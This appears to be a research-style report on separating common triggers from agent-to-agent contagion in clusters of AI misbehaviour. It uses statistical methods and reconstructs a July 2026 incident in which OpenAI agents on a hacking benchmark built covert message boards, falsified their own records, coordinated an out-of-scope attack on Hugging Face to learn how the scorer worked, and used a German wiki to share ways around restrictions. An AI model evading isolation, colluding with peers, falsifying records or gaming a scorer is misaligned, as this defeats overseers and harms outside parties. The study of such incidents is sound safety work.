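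Even so, copies of GPT-OSS were four times as influential as other models on sarcasm, and a further test shows one possible reason. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the explanations, so that each model saw its own answer and reasoning as the peer's, and the peer's as its own. If models favour reasoning that resembles theirs, both GPT-OSS and Llama should have moved further towards the "peer". GPT-OSS's score did rise, from 0.11 to 0.39, but Llama's fell from 0.58 to 0.43, which means both models gave more weight to whatever GPT-OSS had written.

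GPT-OSS wrote explanations of 23 words on average, against 7 for Llama, whose explanations often only asserted an answer. GPT-OSS copies may therefore have been persuasive because they gave better reasons. That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama responded only slightly more to GPT-OSS (0.61) than to its own copies (0.51) on the matched sarcasm items. GPT-OSS may be harder to sway with a thin argument. It may also favor its own way of reasoning. Showing it equally long and detailed explanations from another model would help to distinguish these possibilities.

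The comparison in the table also has limits. The set of uncertain items differed for each pair of models, and some common-sense scores are based on as few as 30 cases. The models were compressed versions of open models, they exchanged only one message, and their answers affected only a label. Laustsen and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold for very large commercial models.

The evidence for a general match effect is therefore weak. In the best available data, the average difference is close to zero on two tasks, and the difference on the third depends on one model. An investigator who finds that copies followed each other shouldn't assume that a different model's note would have had less influence. It would be just as unsafe to rule out a match effect entirely, because none of these studies compared a copy's note with a different model's when the act was harmful.

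### Isolating the match effect

The trouble with comparing "A reads A" and "A reads B" is that models differ in how well they write. Suppose an investigator measures these rates of deletion on the impossible task:

| | Note by A | Note by B |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver A | 40% | 20% |
| Receiver B | 50% | 30% |

Model A follows its own copy's notes twice as often as model B's, a difference of 20 points. Model B also follows A's notes more often than its own copy's, by the same 20 points. Model A writes more persuasive notes, which explains both results without a match effect. If the bottom row were 30% and 50% instead, each model would respond more strongly to its own copy, and a difference in writing ability couldn't explain both results.

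A single number captures this. If s(A, B) is the rate at which receiver A acts after a note by B, then

match effect = ½ × [s(A, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

This gives ½ × (40 + 30 − 20 − 50) = 0 for the first version of the table and ½ × (40 + 50 − 20 − 30) = 20 percentage points for the second. Any fixed advantage of one sender cancels out because its notes appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Any fixed difference between the receivers, such as one model's greater skill with the deletion tool, also cancels out. The same reasoning applies to the averages for the four models above.

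The cancellation works less well when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. Qwen's rate was 90% under a direct request, so it could rise by only 10 points. The investigator should therefore start with "triggered" runs for both models and adjust the task until neither deletes files very often without a note, then check that the notes don't push either model's rate close to 100%.

Keeping the message the same is harder, since two models will never write identical notes. One solution is to give both models the same length limit and the same facts to report, including the command, the file and the outcome. The investigator then discards any note that omits a fact or adds a reason not found in the others. The remaining notes should differ mainly in style. If a match effect appears and style is the cause, the effect should disappear when a third model rewrites all the notes.

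An agent might also trust a note more because it believes that a copy wrote it. Testing this takes a separate experiment in which every receiver gets the same text, labeled either "another copy of you wrote this" or "a different model wrote this". Combining the two experiments, so that each label appears equally often on notes by copies and by strangers, would show whether the style or the label matters. Operators could respond differently to the two results, because removing a label is much easier than disguising a style.

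For inherited work, Wu and colleagues further propose including or omitting the observations, the plan and the unfinished action in all eight combinations. This could show which part of a message influences the recipient. Each part could then come from either a copy or a stranger. A match effect might, for example, appear in the plan, where a model has more freedom in what it writes, but not in a bare command.

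The number of runs needed is a small practical obstacle. With deletion rates around 40%, detecting a match effect of 10 percentage points takes about 190 runs for each of the four combinations of sender and receiver, or roughly 750 in total. Detecting an effect of 5 points takes about 3,000 in total. With 20 runs per combination, the number Wu and colleagues used for each condition, only an effect of about 30 points or more would probably be detected.

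Those runs should use many different notes. If all 190 runs for a combination use one note, the investigator will learn very little about copies in general. It would be much better to use 95 notes from each model, each given twice to each receiver. The notes should come from agents that actually deleted files on the impossible task, because a note that a researcher requested may be clearer or more forceful than one an agent would leave in a log. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend recording natural failures and then replaying them to the same model. To measure the match effect, the investigator would also replay them to a different model.

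## Describing a cluster with mixed causes, worked on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

All of these tests need a model that the investigator can still run. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers could not use it. Investigators of that cluster therefore have to work from records.

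Records can show what an agent had read before it acted. That is enough for a useful description if the investigator takes one behaviour at a time, since the same agent may start one behaviour by itself and pick up another from its peers. For each behaviour, the investigator should write down the trigger, the seeds, the channel, the followers and whatever remains unknown.

### Four patterns

Sometimes many copies respond separately to a trigger, as all twelve agents did in the common-cause version of the file deletions. In a chain, one copy's output leads a second copy to act, whose output leads a third to act, and so on. A trigger can also produce several seeds that each start a chain, as in the fleet of 1,000 copies, where 20 seeds led to about 80 followers.

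In a broadcast, one copy's post directly reaches many others, perhaps hundreds. The contagion version of the afternoon was a small broadcast, since eleven agents followed one note. A broadcast, like the harmful "fix" on a page that 500 agents consult, is contagion from the author to each reader but a common cause among the readers. The readers' acts may look just like separate responses to a faulty task.

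The average reproduction number is the same for a chain and a broadcast of the same size. If one seed leads to eleven followers, the average is eleven divided by twelve agents, or 0.92, whether each agent passed the act to the next or all eleven read the same note. But blocking the sixth agent in a single-file chain would prevent seven deletions, its own and the six after it, while blocking one reader of the note would prevent only one. To tell the patterns apart, the investigator has to find out whose output each agent read.

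### Looking for ways to cheat

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a piece of software with one specified vulnerability and must use it to retrieve a hidden string, which proves that the break-in worked. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal package repository, and some discovered they could leave text there. According to METR, which investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

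The trouble began with tasks that ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally made impossible. By one estimate, agents can't break into 30–40% of the test's targets using the specified vulnerability. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. Many looked in the repository, probably because the tasks involve existing software and other versions of it might help. An agent could get this far without hearing from any other, so the behaviour is consistent with agents responding separately to a trigger.

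The strength of the trigger is harder to estimate. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts that METR studied by searching for the board's name, so those transcripts leave out agents that gave up on an impossible task or cheated alone. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the targets, 6,000 to 8,000 had impossible tasks, at least five times as many as used the board. In that case, an impossible task would usually not have been enough to lead an agent to the board.

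### Two boards, founded separately

By 17:00 UTC on July 8, agents were leaving each other messages in one part of the repository. About five hours later, an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 started a second message board in another part, without knowing about the first. The second board became the main one. The agent had already learned that it could write to the repository, and when it concluded that its task was impossible, it left a message asking for help.

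PHASEONE10841 therefore counts as a seed for the founding of boards, although it wasn't completely cut off from other agents. It had seen traces of their downloads, which showed that there were others to write to. The traces contained no message board for it to copy, but without them it might not have thought of posting.

Events a few days earlier also suggest that agents could invent boards repeatedly. Agents had been using the repository to communicate in late June, and their traffic caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository on July 6 and, by its own account, erased all the old messages. The first agents in METR's records started on the evening of July 7. Within about 20 hours, agents were using a new board, so erasing the messages had not removed whatever led agents to write them.

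The agents may have learned the habit in training. OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned boards in training from May. If training rewarded runs in which a board had helped, later copies could have inherited the habit through their weights without reading any old messages. By the definitions used here, this would be a common cause even though the earlier copies' behaviour had shaped the later ones, because nothing from the earlier copies entered the later copies' contexts. METR couldn't check this, since its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

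### Posting and taking orders

Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, and within six hours 76 had. PHASEONE10841 mistakenly concluded that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, when they had found its board and begun to post on it. An investigator who had only the times of the posts could easily make the same mistake, but the transcripts show agents finding other agents' messages and then deciding to reply.

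The founder wasn't entirely wrong, however. Many agents found the board while looking for ways around their own tasks, so they reached it largely as separate responses to the trigger, then posted in response to what they read there. At first, that was a broadcast from one author. As the board filled, a newcomer could read posts from dozens of agents, and deleting the founder's message would have changed very little. Even at the start, some of these agents might have ended up on the earlier board if the founder had never posted.

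The board's growth is also a poor measure of how fast the practice spread. Many agents joined after OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11. Activity fell sharply after about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because some outside process ended them. On a graph, the rise and fall would look like an outbreak followed by recovery.

Chains are easiest to see in how agents delegated work. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget. It took over the founder's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that led back to PHASEONE[big]. For some of this work, recruiters looked for volunteers to run experiments that might ruin the volunteers' own tasks. An OpenAI researcher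 pointed out that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers.

### Inventing a mailbox and copying one

The mailboxes on the board show how records can help separate parallel invention from copying. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a personal directory where others could leave it messages, and announced this on the board. Nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent ran into trouble because the board's top level had too many entries. It reasoned that a directory for replies was not "the existing convention" and that it might introduce one.

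METR believes that the second agent invented the mailbox independently. It could have seen the first agent's announcement, but its reasoning suggests that it hadn't, and it used the name "inbox" rather than "mailbox". Both agents were also dealing with the same overcrowded board. Agents had crowded the board by following one another onto it, so the trigger for this behaviour was itself a result of contagion.

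The first clear case of copying came about eight hours after the second invention. An agent looked at another's seven-minute-old inbox, reasoned that it would adopt "this new convention", and created its own. The transcript shows what the agent read and why it acted, which is much stronger evidence than timing alone. We can't tell from this case how many of the later mailboxes were copies.

Among people, an arbitrary shared detail is often good evidence of copying, which is why teachers look for identical mistakes in homework. It is weaker evidence among copies of a model, because two copies might well choose the same odd name for a mailbox without any contact, just as the runs asked about Feynman began their answers identically. The different names are therefore useful evidence against copying, though a shared name would have been only weak evidence for it.

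Invention and spread were also separate steps in a more serious case, in which agents falsified parts of their own records. At least three agents seem to have managed this before another agent did so and posted a ready-made version. One of the three stopped running seconds after it succeeded, and the other two apparently never posted anything others could easily use. By the end of July 9, at least 30 agents had falsified something. METR isn't sure why the earlier inventions didn't spread. If they didn't spread because nobody had posted a usable version, blocking the ready-made post would have prevented many of the later cases, even though invention was fairly common.

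### Joining the attack

On July 10, agent 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them. Early the next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and another agent reproduced the result and posted it. A third agent saw this, dropped its own project, sent out an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

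This was a broadcast that other agents relayed. The agents' tasks can't easily explain such a sudden rise, because many of these agents had been working on the same tasks for hours without joining. METR bases the figure of over 90% on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Their earlier behaviour can be compared only roughly with their later behaviour, because their budgets were running down in the meantime and other plans may have failed. The figure also includes agents that took part only briefly. In METR's chart of individual agents, those that reached the board after the attack had picked up joined it very quickly.

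A mistaken belief also helped trigger the attack. Within hours of founding the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they believed, based on a paper about ExploitGym, that the scorer would check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI's version ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed. Instead, they attacked Hugging Face, largely to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents got the belief from the paper and others from the board, so it arose partly from a common cause and partly through contagion.

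An AI classifier labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour (an agent could have several). It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help peers or return favours in 21. METR didn't check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, the post worked mainly by showing the agents an opportunity, and imitation mattered less. An agent with very different weights could have used the same opportunity, so the rise to 90% isn't by itself evidence that copies are especially ready to follow each other. An experiment could separate opportunity from imitation by showing some agents the working result and telling others only that their peers were attacking.

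One agent knew that the attack was out of scope but gave both kinds of cause for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This makes a mixed cause plausible, but we can't tell from the agent's stated reasons what it would have done without its peers.

The board could also restrain agents. One agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Agent 38148c, which had found the credentials, vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. Closing the board would have removed this veto along with the harmful messages. Another agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part.

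| Behaviour | Trigger | Seeds | Channel | Followers | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for ways to cheat | impossible task | probably most agents that did so early on | none needed | more once the board filled with suggestions | how many agents with impossible tasks didn't cheat |
| Founding a board | impossible task, at least for the second founder | two | traces of downloads showed that others were there | none identified | whether training had taught the habit |
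| Posting on the main board | impossible task | its founder | the board | over 50 within hours, about 1,200 by July 13 | how many would have used the earlier board |
| Creating a mailbox | overcrowded board | apparently two | the board | at least one clear copier | how many later mailboxes were copies |
| Joining the attack | impossible task and a false belief about scoring | a few agents that found credentials and a way in | the board | most of about 700 | how many would have joined without a working result |

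### Two models on one board

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which METR calls HPIM, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. These shares don't show that HPIM was nineteen times as susceptible as Sol, because METR doesn't say how many copies of each model OpenAI launched. If OpenAI launched nineteen copies of HPIM for every copy of Sol, equal susceptibility would produce the same shares.

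A rougher comparison is possible among agents that encountered the board. OpenAI's search for the board's name returned transcripts from 1,074 HPIM agents and 122 Sol agents. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran HPIM, about 665 HPIM agents and 35 Sol agents took part, or roughly 60% and 30%, respectively, of those that had encountered it. The weights may explain some of this difference. But the 35 comes from a rounded percentage, and the two models may have had different budgets, tasks and starting times. For instance, Sol agents that started late or ran out of budget early would have had less chance to join.

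Most of the agents on the board ran HPIM, but copies of Sol joined too, so an agent didn't need the same weights as the author to follow a post. The two models come from one developer, though, and may share much of their training. METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, which would be better evidence that the habit doesn't depend on one set of weights.

Shared weights might still have helped the agents understand each other. In its first message, PHASEONE10841 used a few capitalised words to name its task, say that the bug had "no consumer", and ask for ideas. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. METR suggests that they may have had an implicit shared context because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

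This would be a match effect if the similar weights were responsible, but not if the similar tasks were, since an agent that had spent hours on ExploitGym would recognise the jargon whatever model it ran. The incident records can't separate the two explanations because nearly every agent that read the messages had both a related model and a related task. An investigator could instead give the same messages to Sol and to an unrelated model, with and without an ExploitGym task in their contexts, and test what each understood. Sol agents and the unrelated model would have to write the messages, since HPIM is unavailable.

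### How far to trust the account

METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, and they believe the agents in this final set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages on the main board. This coverage is very good for tracing who read what, but much less useful for finding where the behaviour started, because OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the July 6 wipe. In that transcript, the agent finds a message board that others are already using.

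OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But those conclusions are about what the agents did and how they reasoned. Redacted details about launch numbers, budgets and HPIM's training matter much more for working out what the weights contributed.

The order of events is fairly certain, although the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. When they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours, 99.8% of about 139,000 estimates were within five minutes of the true time. But the test over-represents stretches where known times are close together, and the largest error was about nine hours. A gap of a few minutes between two agents' acts is therefore not enough to establish which agent influenced the other, unless the transcript or the board also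 shows the order.

A more serious weakness is that AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, did most of the analysis. They made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they often sided with the agents whose transcripts they were reading. METR worries that the analysis agents' summaries may exaggerate how well the agents in the incident coordinated, and it can't rule out that the analysis agents were deliberately deceptive. Such exaggeration would make contagion look more important than it was. Claims based on an agent's own words or on a traceable message, such as the copied mailbox, are more reliable than totals from a classifier.

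Critics objected to the terms as well as the methods. They argued that an investigation is not independent when the company being investigated chooses the dates, limits the questions, can redact the text and decides whether to invite the investigators back. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It acknowledges that it considered how its wording might affect companies' willingness to allow future investigations, but stands by its findings. The criticism is a reason to be cautious about what lies outside the agreed questions, but less of a reason to doubt the main sequence of events, which reflects poorly on OpenAI.

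OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and METR hadn't seen it beforehand. In Wu and colleagues' summary of that report, an internal research model mainly drove the intrusion and used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks. This description covers the weights and the trigger but not the agents' messages. It fits the search for ways to cheat quite well, but it can't explain why hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face on the same morning.

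### The German wiki

A second episode, which came to light in September 2026, is much harder to describe in this way. Fortune (2026), citing a group of independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective, reports that for about two months OpenAI's agents used a nearly inactive programming wiki in German, DSEWiki, as their message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts while looking for unauthorised AI behaviour. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki in this way, but the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page records that the company disputed calling the activity hacking.

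The technology site tbreak reports that agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on May 11 and first succeeded on May 24. It says that activity rose sharply in June, and that the agents began to address one another, pool answers and share ways around restrictions. This could be triggered seeds followed by contagion, in which agents reached the wikis separately and only later responded to each other. But an agent can read a post that isn't addressed to it, so contagion may have begun before June.

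Each explanation that Wu and colleagues offer for agents converging on one site would leave different records. If the agents' tasks or tools mentioned the wiki, it should appear in their instructions. If the agents found it independently, their early transcripts should show them trying many sites, which fits the attempts on several wikis in May. If they learned of it through a hidden channel, earlier messages should name the site. They could also have found it through the public web, perhaps because earlier agents' posts had appeared in search results, and that would be contagion through a channel outside OpenAI's systems.

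Shared weights could have helped copies find the same wiki independently, since copies searching for a page they can edit may try the same places in the same order. It is therefore less surprising for copies to converge on an obscure German wiki than for unrelated agents to do so, though the convergence still needs an explanation.

Unlike the Hugging Face transcripts, page histories don't show what an agent read before it posted, so investigators can't use them to separate seeds from followers. The number of agents is also uncertain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-given names, but one agent may have used several names and several agents may have shared one. The agents may also have had a common reason to post. Simon Willison thinks their tasks had a time limit, which would have given each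 agent a reason to share answers whether or not others had already done so.

An investigator could easily misread the similar prefixes that agents used on two boards, because the resemblance alone can't show whether they were copied or were separate solutions to different sorting problems. According to Willison's timeline, agents on the wiki noticed on June 19 that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made backup copies with names that began with "ZZZ". Three weeks later, agents on the main board in OpenAI's repository began their messages with "zz". METR attributes the later prefix to the agents' usual tool, which listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so names beginning with "zz" came first. PHASEONE10841 may also have got the idea from an entry called "zzhacked" that it happened to see.

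## Apportioning a cluster between trigger, messages and weights

A company that has identified the trigger, seeds and followers in a cluster may still need to say how much of the harm came from each cause, if only to fill in the percentages on its incident form. We can't calculate those percentages from the records of the Hugging Face attack, because nobody knows how the same agents would have behaved without the message board. We do know every probability for the invented fleet of 1,000 susceptible copies, so we can divide its cluster by several methods and compare the results. There, the faulty task produced 20 seeds and their messages produced 80 followers, for a total of 100 acts.

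### Counting followers and removing causes

The simplest method is to trace each act's ancestry, label the act as a seed's or a follower's, and report the followers' share, which is 80% here. This requires good records of what each agent read, but no estimate of what would have happened otherwise. However, it ignores the trigger's part in the followers' acts. If the readers had been working on ordinary tasks, the same 20 seeds would have led to about 2 followers instead of 80.

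An attributable fraction is the share of events that would not have happened without a given factor. To calculate it, we remove that factor, leave the others in place and work out the new total.

| Removed | Seeds | Reproduction number | Total acts | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 | 2 × 0.40 = 0.8 | 20 / (1 − 0.8) = 100 | |
| Channel | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
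| Trigger | 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 | 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 | 1 / (1 − 0.1) = 1.1 | 99% |
| Weights (replaced by a model that never acts) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The three fractions add up to 279%. An investigator who expects shares of a whole will suspect a mistake, but the arithmetic is right.

### Why the fractions exceed 100%

The explanation comes from a model of causation that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes the model as a set of causal mechanisms, each made up of several component causes. Every component of a mechanism is necessary for that mechanism to produce the disease, and the same component may belong to several mechanisms.

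We can sort the fleet's 100 acts in the same way, by the factors they needed. Susceptible copies would commit 1 act with neither the trigger nor the channel, 20 with only the trigger, and 1.1 with only the channel. So 1 act needed neither factor, 19 needed only the trigger, 0.1 needed only the channel, and the remaining 79.9 needed both.

| Factors needed | Acts |
|---|---|
| Weights only | 1 |
| Weights and trigger | 19 |
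| Weights and channel | 0.1 |
| Weights, trigger and channel | 79.9 |

Removing the channel, removing the trigger or replacing the weights would each prevent the 79.9 acts that needed all three factors, so the attributable fractions count each of those acts three times. The full sum is 1 × 1 + 19 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 79.9 × 3 ≈ 279.

The same arithmetic applies in cancer research to people exposed to both asbestos and tobacco smoke. Some develop lung cancer only because of the combination, and Greenland and Robins (1988) point out in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* that such cases count towards the fractions for both exposures. Among people with both exposures, the fractions add up to more than one. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) gives an invented example in which 35 of 1,000 people develop a disease, 21 of them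 because of smoking and another exposure together. Removing only smoking would prevent those 21 cases and any that smoking caused without the other exposure.

The sorting assumes that no factor ever prevents an act, but messages sometimes do, as when one of the agents on the Hugging Face board vetoed another's plan. In a fleet where some messages prevented acts, 79.9 would be the number of acts that messages caused minus the number they prevented.

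An attributable fraction also depends on what else is present. Greenland and Robins use the gene for phenylketonuria, which can lead to severe intellectual disability only if the diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population that eats little phenylalanine, the fraction attributable to the gene approaches zero. In the fleet, the channel's attributable fraction is 80% on the faulty task but only 10% on ordinary tasks, where closing the channel would reduce the average from 1.1 acts to 1. The 80% therefore should not be applied to other incidents as a measure of how dangerous shared logs are.

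### Acts that messages only brought forward

Ancestry and removal both attributed 80% to the channel, but the two measures can differ. In the mixed version of the file-deletion afternoon, nine of the twelve agents that deleted files were followers, so ancestry gives 75%. About two of the eighteen agents that read the note would have deleted their files without it, so removing the note would have left about five deletions instead of twelve, an attributable fraction of about 60%.

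Greenland and Robins distinguish two meanings of "attributable". The excess fraction counts only cases that would not have occurred by a given time without the exposure. The etiologic fraction counts every case in which the exposure played a part, including cases it only made happen sooner. Here, "attributable fraction" means the excess fraction. The followers' share is closer to the etiologic fraction, but it also counts followers whose acts were not influenced by the message they had read.

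The two fractions can differ widely. In one of their examples, 24 soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test develop leukemia within twenty years, when 18 would have without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6 out of 24, or 25%. If the radiation caused new cancers in six people and did nothing to the others, the etiologic fraction is also 25%. But if it made everyone's leukemia start five years early, it harmed all 24, and the etiologic fraction is 100%. The same counts fit both accounts, and a larger study wouldn't help distinguish them.

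For agents, this matters whenever a message speeds up something that was likely anyway. Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the time lost directly, for example in years of life. For agents, the equivalent is how much sooner the act happens. In the earlier example of an agent stuck on an impossible task, the hourly chance of deletion was 10% without the note and 50% with it. If nobody intervenes, the note cuts the average wait from ten hours to two. An operator can estimate this eight-hour difference from reruns, and unlike the excess fraction, it doesn't depend on when the investigator stops counting.

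### Making the shares add up

Some forms, insurers and budget committees require shares that add up to 100%. The Shapley value provides such shares. A factor's Shapley value is the number of acts it contributes when the factors are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

With the susceptible weights already in place, we can add the trigger and the channel in only two orders. If the trigger comes first, it raises the total from 1 act to 20, adding 19, and the channel then adds 80. If the channel comes first, it adds only 0.1, and the trigger then adds 98.9. Averaged over the two orders, the trigger adds about 59 acts and the channel about 40, which add up to the 99 acts beyond the one that would have happened anyway.

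The weights can also count as a factor, which joins when the susceptible model replaces one that never acts. There are then six orders.

| Order | Weights add | Trigger adds | Channel adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, trigger, channel | 1 | 19 | 80 |
| Weights, channel, trigger | 1 | 98.9 | 0.1 |
| Trigger, weights, channel | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Channel, weights, trigger | 1.1 | 98.9 | 0 |
| Trigger, channel, weights | 100 | 0 | 0 |
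| Channel, trigger, weights | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 37 | 36 | 27 |

The sorted acts give the same result, because the Shapley value divides each act equally among the factors it needed. The channel gets a third of the 79.9 acts that needed all three factors and half of the 0.1 that needed only the channel and the weights.

So for the same fleet, the channel's share is 80% by ancestry or removal, about 40% when the credit is split with the trigger, and 27% when the weights are also counted as a factor. If we add permission to delete files, without which no copy could have acted, the channel's share falls to 20%. A Shapley percentage means very little unless the report also names the factors that went into it.

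We can also divide the acts among individual copies. As the earlier comparison of one copy with the whole fleet showed, giving one random copy safe weights prevents about 0.5 acts. Adding this up over all 1,000 copies gives 500, because it counts the same acts repeatedly. If all the copies in the line that led to an act share the credit for it equally, the shares add up to the actual 100 acts, or 0.1 per copy.

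Removal figures do add up for the seeds, since no seed descends from another. Blocking one seed prevents five acts on average, and blocking all 20 prevents 100. But an investigator who divides each act equally along its line of descent would credit a typical seed with only about two acts.

### Estimating ancestry from timing

All these methods are easier when transcripts show what each agent read. For the German wiki, investigators had only posts and their times. Researchers who study aftershocks and financial trades also have to infer ancestry from timing, and many of them use a Hawkes process, a model in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

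λ(t) = μ + Σ n·h(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of events at time t, and the sum covers every earlier event i, at time tᵢ. The background rate, μ, is the rate at which events occur without being triggered by earlier ones. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. The function h describes how those further events are spread over time. *Super-linear scaling of offsprings at criticality in branching processes* (2013) explains that such a process is equivalent to a set of family trees. Each background event starts a tree, and every event in the tree produces offspring by the same rule.

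For agents, background events are seeds, offspring are followers, and n is the reproduction number. Each follower in the model has exactly one parent, so the followers' share of a finished cluster equals the average number of offspring per event. The fleet's reproduction number of 0.8 therefore corresponds to 80 followers in 100 acts. Assuming a single parent is much less realistic on a crowded message board.

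The model gives only a probability that each event is a follower. Suppose the background rate is 2 deletions an hour, the branching ratio is 0.8, and a deletion's influence fades exponentially with an average delay of six minutes. If a deletion comes six minutes after the only earlier one, the earlier deletion adds 0.8 × 10 × e⁻¹ ≈ 2.9 an hour to the rate. The probability that the new deletion is a follower is 2.9 / (2 + 2.9), or about 60%. After a gap of thirty minutes, it would be only about 3%. Adding these probabilities over all the deletions gives the expected number of followers.

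A shared shock also produces events close together, and a model that assumes a constant background rate has to treat the burst as offspring. An operator could make this mistake even with the channel closed. Suppose the fleet averages 1 act on an ordinary afternoon and 20 on the one afternoon in ten when a faulty task arrives. The daily counts then have a mean of 2.9 and a variance of 35.4. In a Hawkes process whose chains finish within the day, the variance divided by the mean is 1 / (1 − n)². An operator who fitted that formula would get n = 0.71 and report that 71% of the acts were followers, when there were none.

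Real estimates go wrong in the same way. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) reports a test on artificial data in which no event influenced any other but the background rate shifted. The fitted branching ratio was close to 1 instead of 0, and residual analysis, a standard check of the fit, didn't reveal the error. In *Estimation of the Hawkes Process With Renewal Immigration Using the EM Algorithm* (2014), the true ratio was 0.5 but the background events came in bursts. Models with a steady background typically overestimated the ratio by 0.17 or 0.31, depending on the form used for how influence fades.

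A background rate that varies too smoothly isn't enough of a correction either. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) reports branching ratios of 0.89 and 0.84 for two trading sessions with a smooth background, and 0.54 and 0.47 with a more flexible one. According to *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024), the same bias affected a debate about whether financial markets operate at the critical point where n reaches 1. Earthquake models have similar problems. For agents, the investigator should at least allow the background rate to jump whenever the operator sends out new tasks, starts another batch or changes the model version. But a background that can follow every burst will absorb real contagion.

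Fast growth doesn't prove contagion either. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) estimates the branching ratio from growth as n = 1 + γ/β, where γ is the rate at which activity grows exponentially and β is the rate at which influence fades. Deletions that double every hour, with an average delay of half an hour between an act and its followers, would give an estimate of n = 1.35. But a scheduling script that sent the faulty task to twice as many agents each hour would produce the same curve. The paper argues for inferring which act triggered which instead of relying on growth alone.

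Even an accurate branching ratio doesn't separate the messages' effect from the trigger's, since most of the fleet's followers also depend on the faulty task. The model assigns no share to the weights, because it absorbs their effect into μ and n.

### How economists divided up corporate defaults

Companies, like agents in a cluster, tend to fail close together. A recession may weaken many at once, or one failure may cause others, as when a supplier collapses and its customers can't get parts. Economists have tried to separate these explanations statistically, and their results show how much an investigator can learn without transcripts.

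In *Common Failings* (2007), Das, Duffie and colleagues tested whether observable conditions could explain the clustering of defaults, using data on 2,770 US firms and 495 defaults between 1979 and 2004. They estimated each firm's changing risk of default from its finances and share price, and from interest rates and the stock market. They then divided the period into intervals of unequal length, each with the same expected number of defaults, such as four. If firms defaulted independently given these risks, the number of defaults per interval would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of four. The actual numbers varied more than this distribution predicts, for every interval size the researchers tried.

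The unexplained part was fairly small, since an extra correlation of 1–4% between firms was enough to match the actual clustering. As a rough comparison, earlier researchers had estimated correlations of about 14–20% without first removing the effect of observable conditions. Das and colleagues found mild evidence that they had left out a relevant condition, industrial production growth. Including it didn't remove the excess clustering, but they accepted that other missing conditions might explain some of it.

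Kramer and Löffler (2010), in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, showed that the result was fragile. Using similar data, they found that more than half of all defaults occurred around the 1st and 15th of the month, presumably because many bond payments fall due then. When they allowed for this pattern and estimated each month's risks only from information available beforehand, most of the tests no longer showed excess clustering. They attributed the one exception to overestimated default risks. Failures among agents that receive their tasks on the hour could likewise cluster and be mistaken for contagion.

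In *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) instead added a hidden factor, frailty, that raises or lowers every firm's risk together. They estimated its level from whether defaults came more or less often than observable conditions predicted. Between 1980 and 2004, frailty changed the average default rate by a factor of about two or more. Of 1,813 firms active at the start of 1998, 195 defaulted in the next five years. The forecast with frailty gave roughly a one-in-ten chance of a number that high, but without frailty the chance would have seemed negligible.

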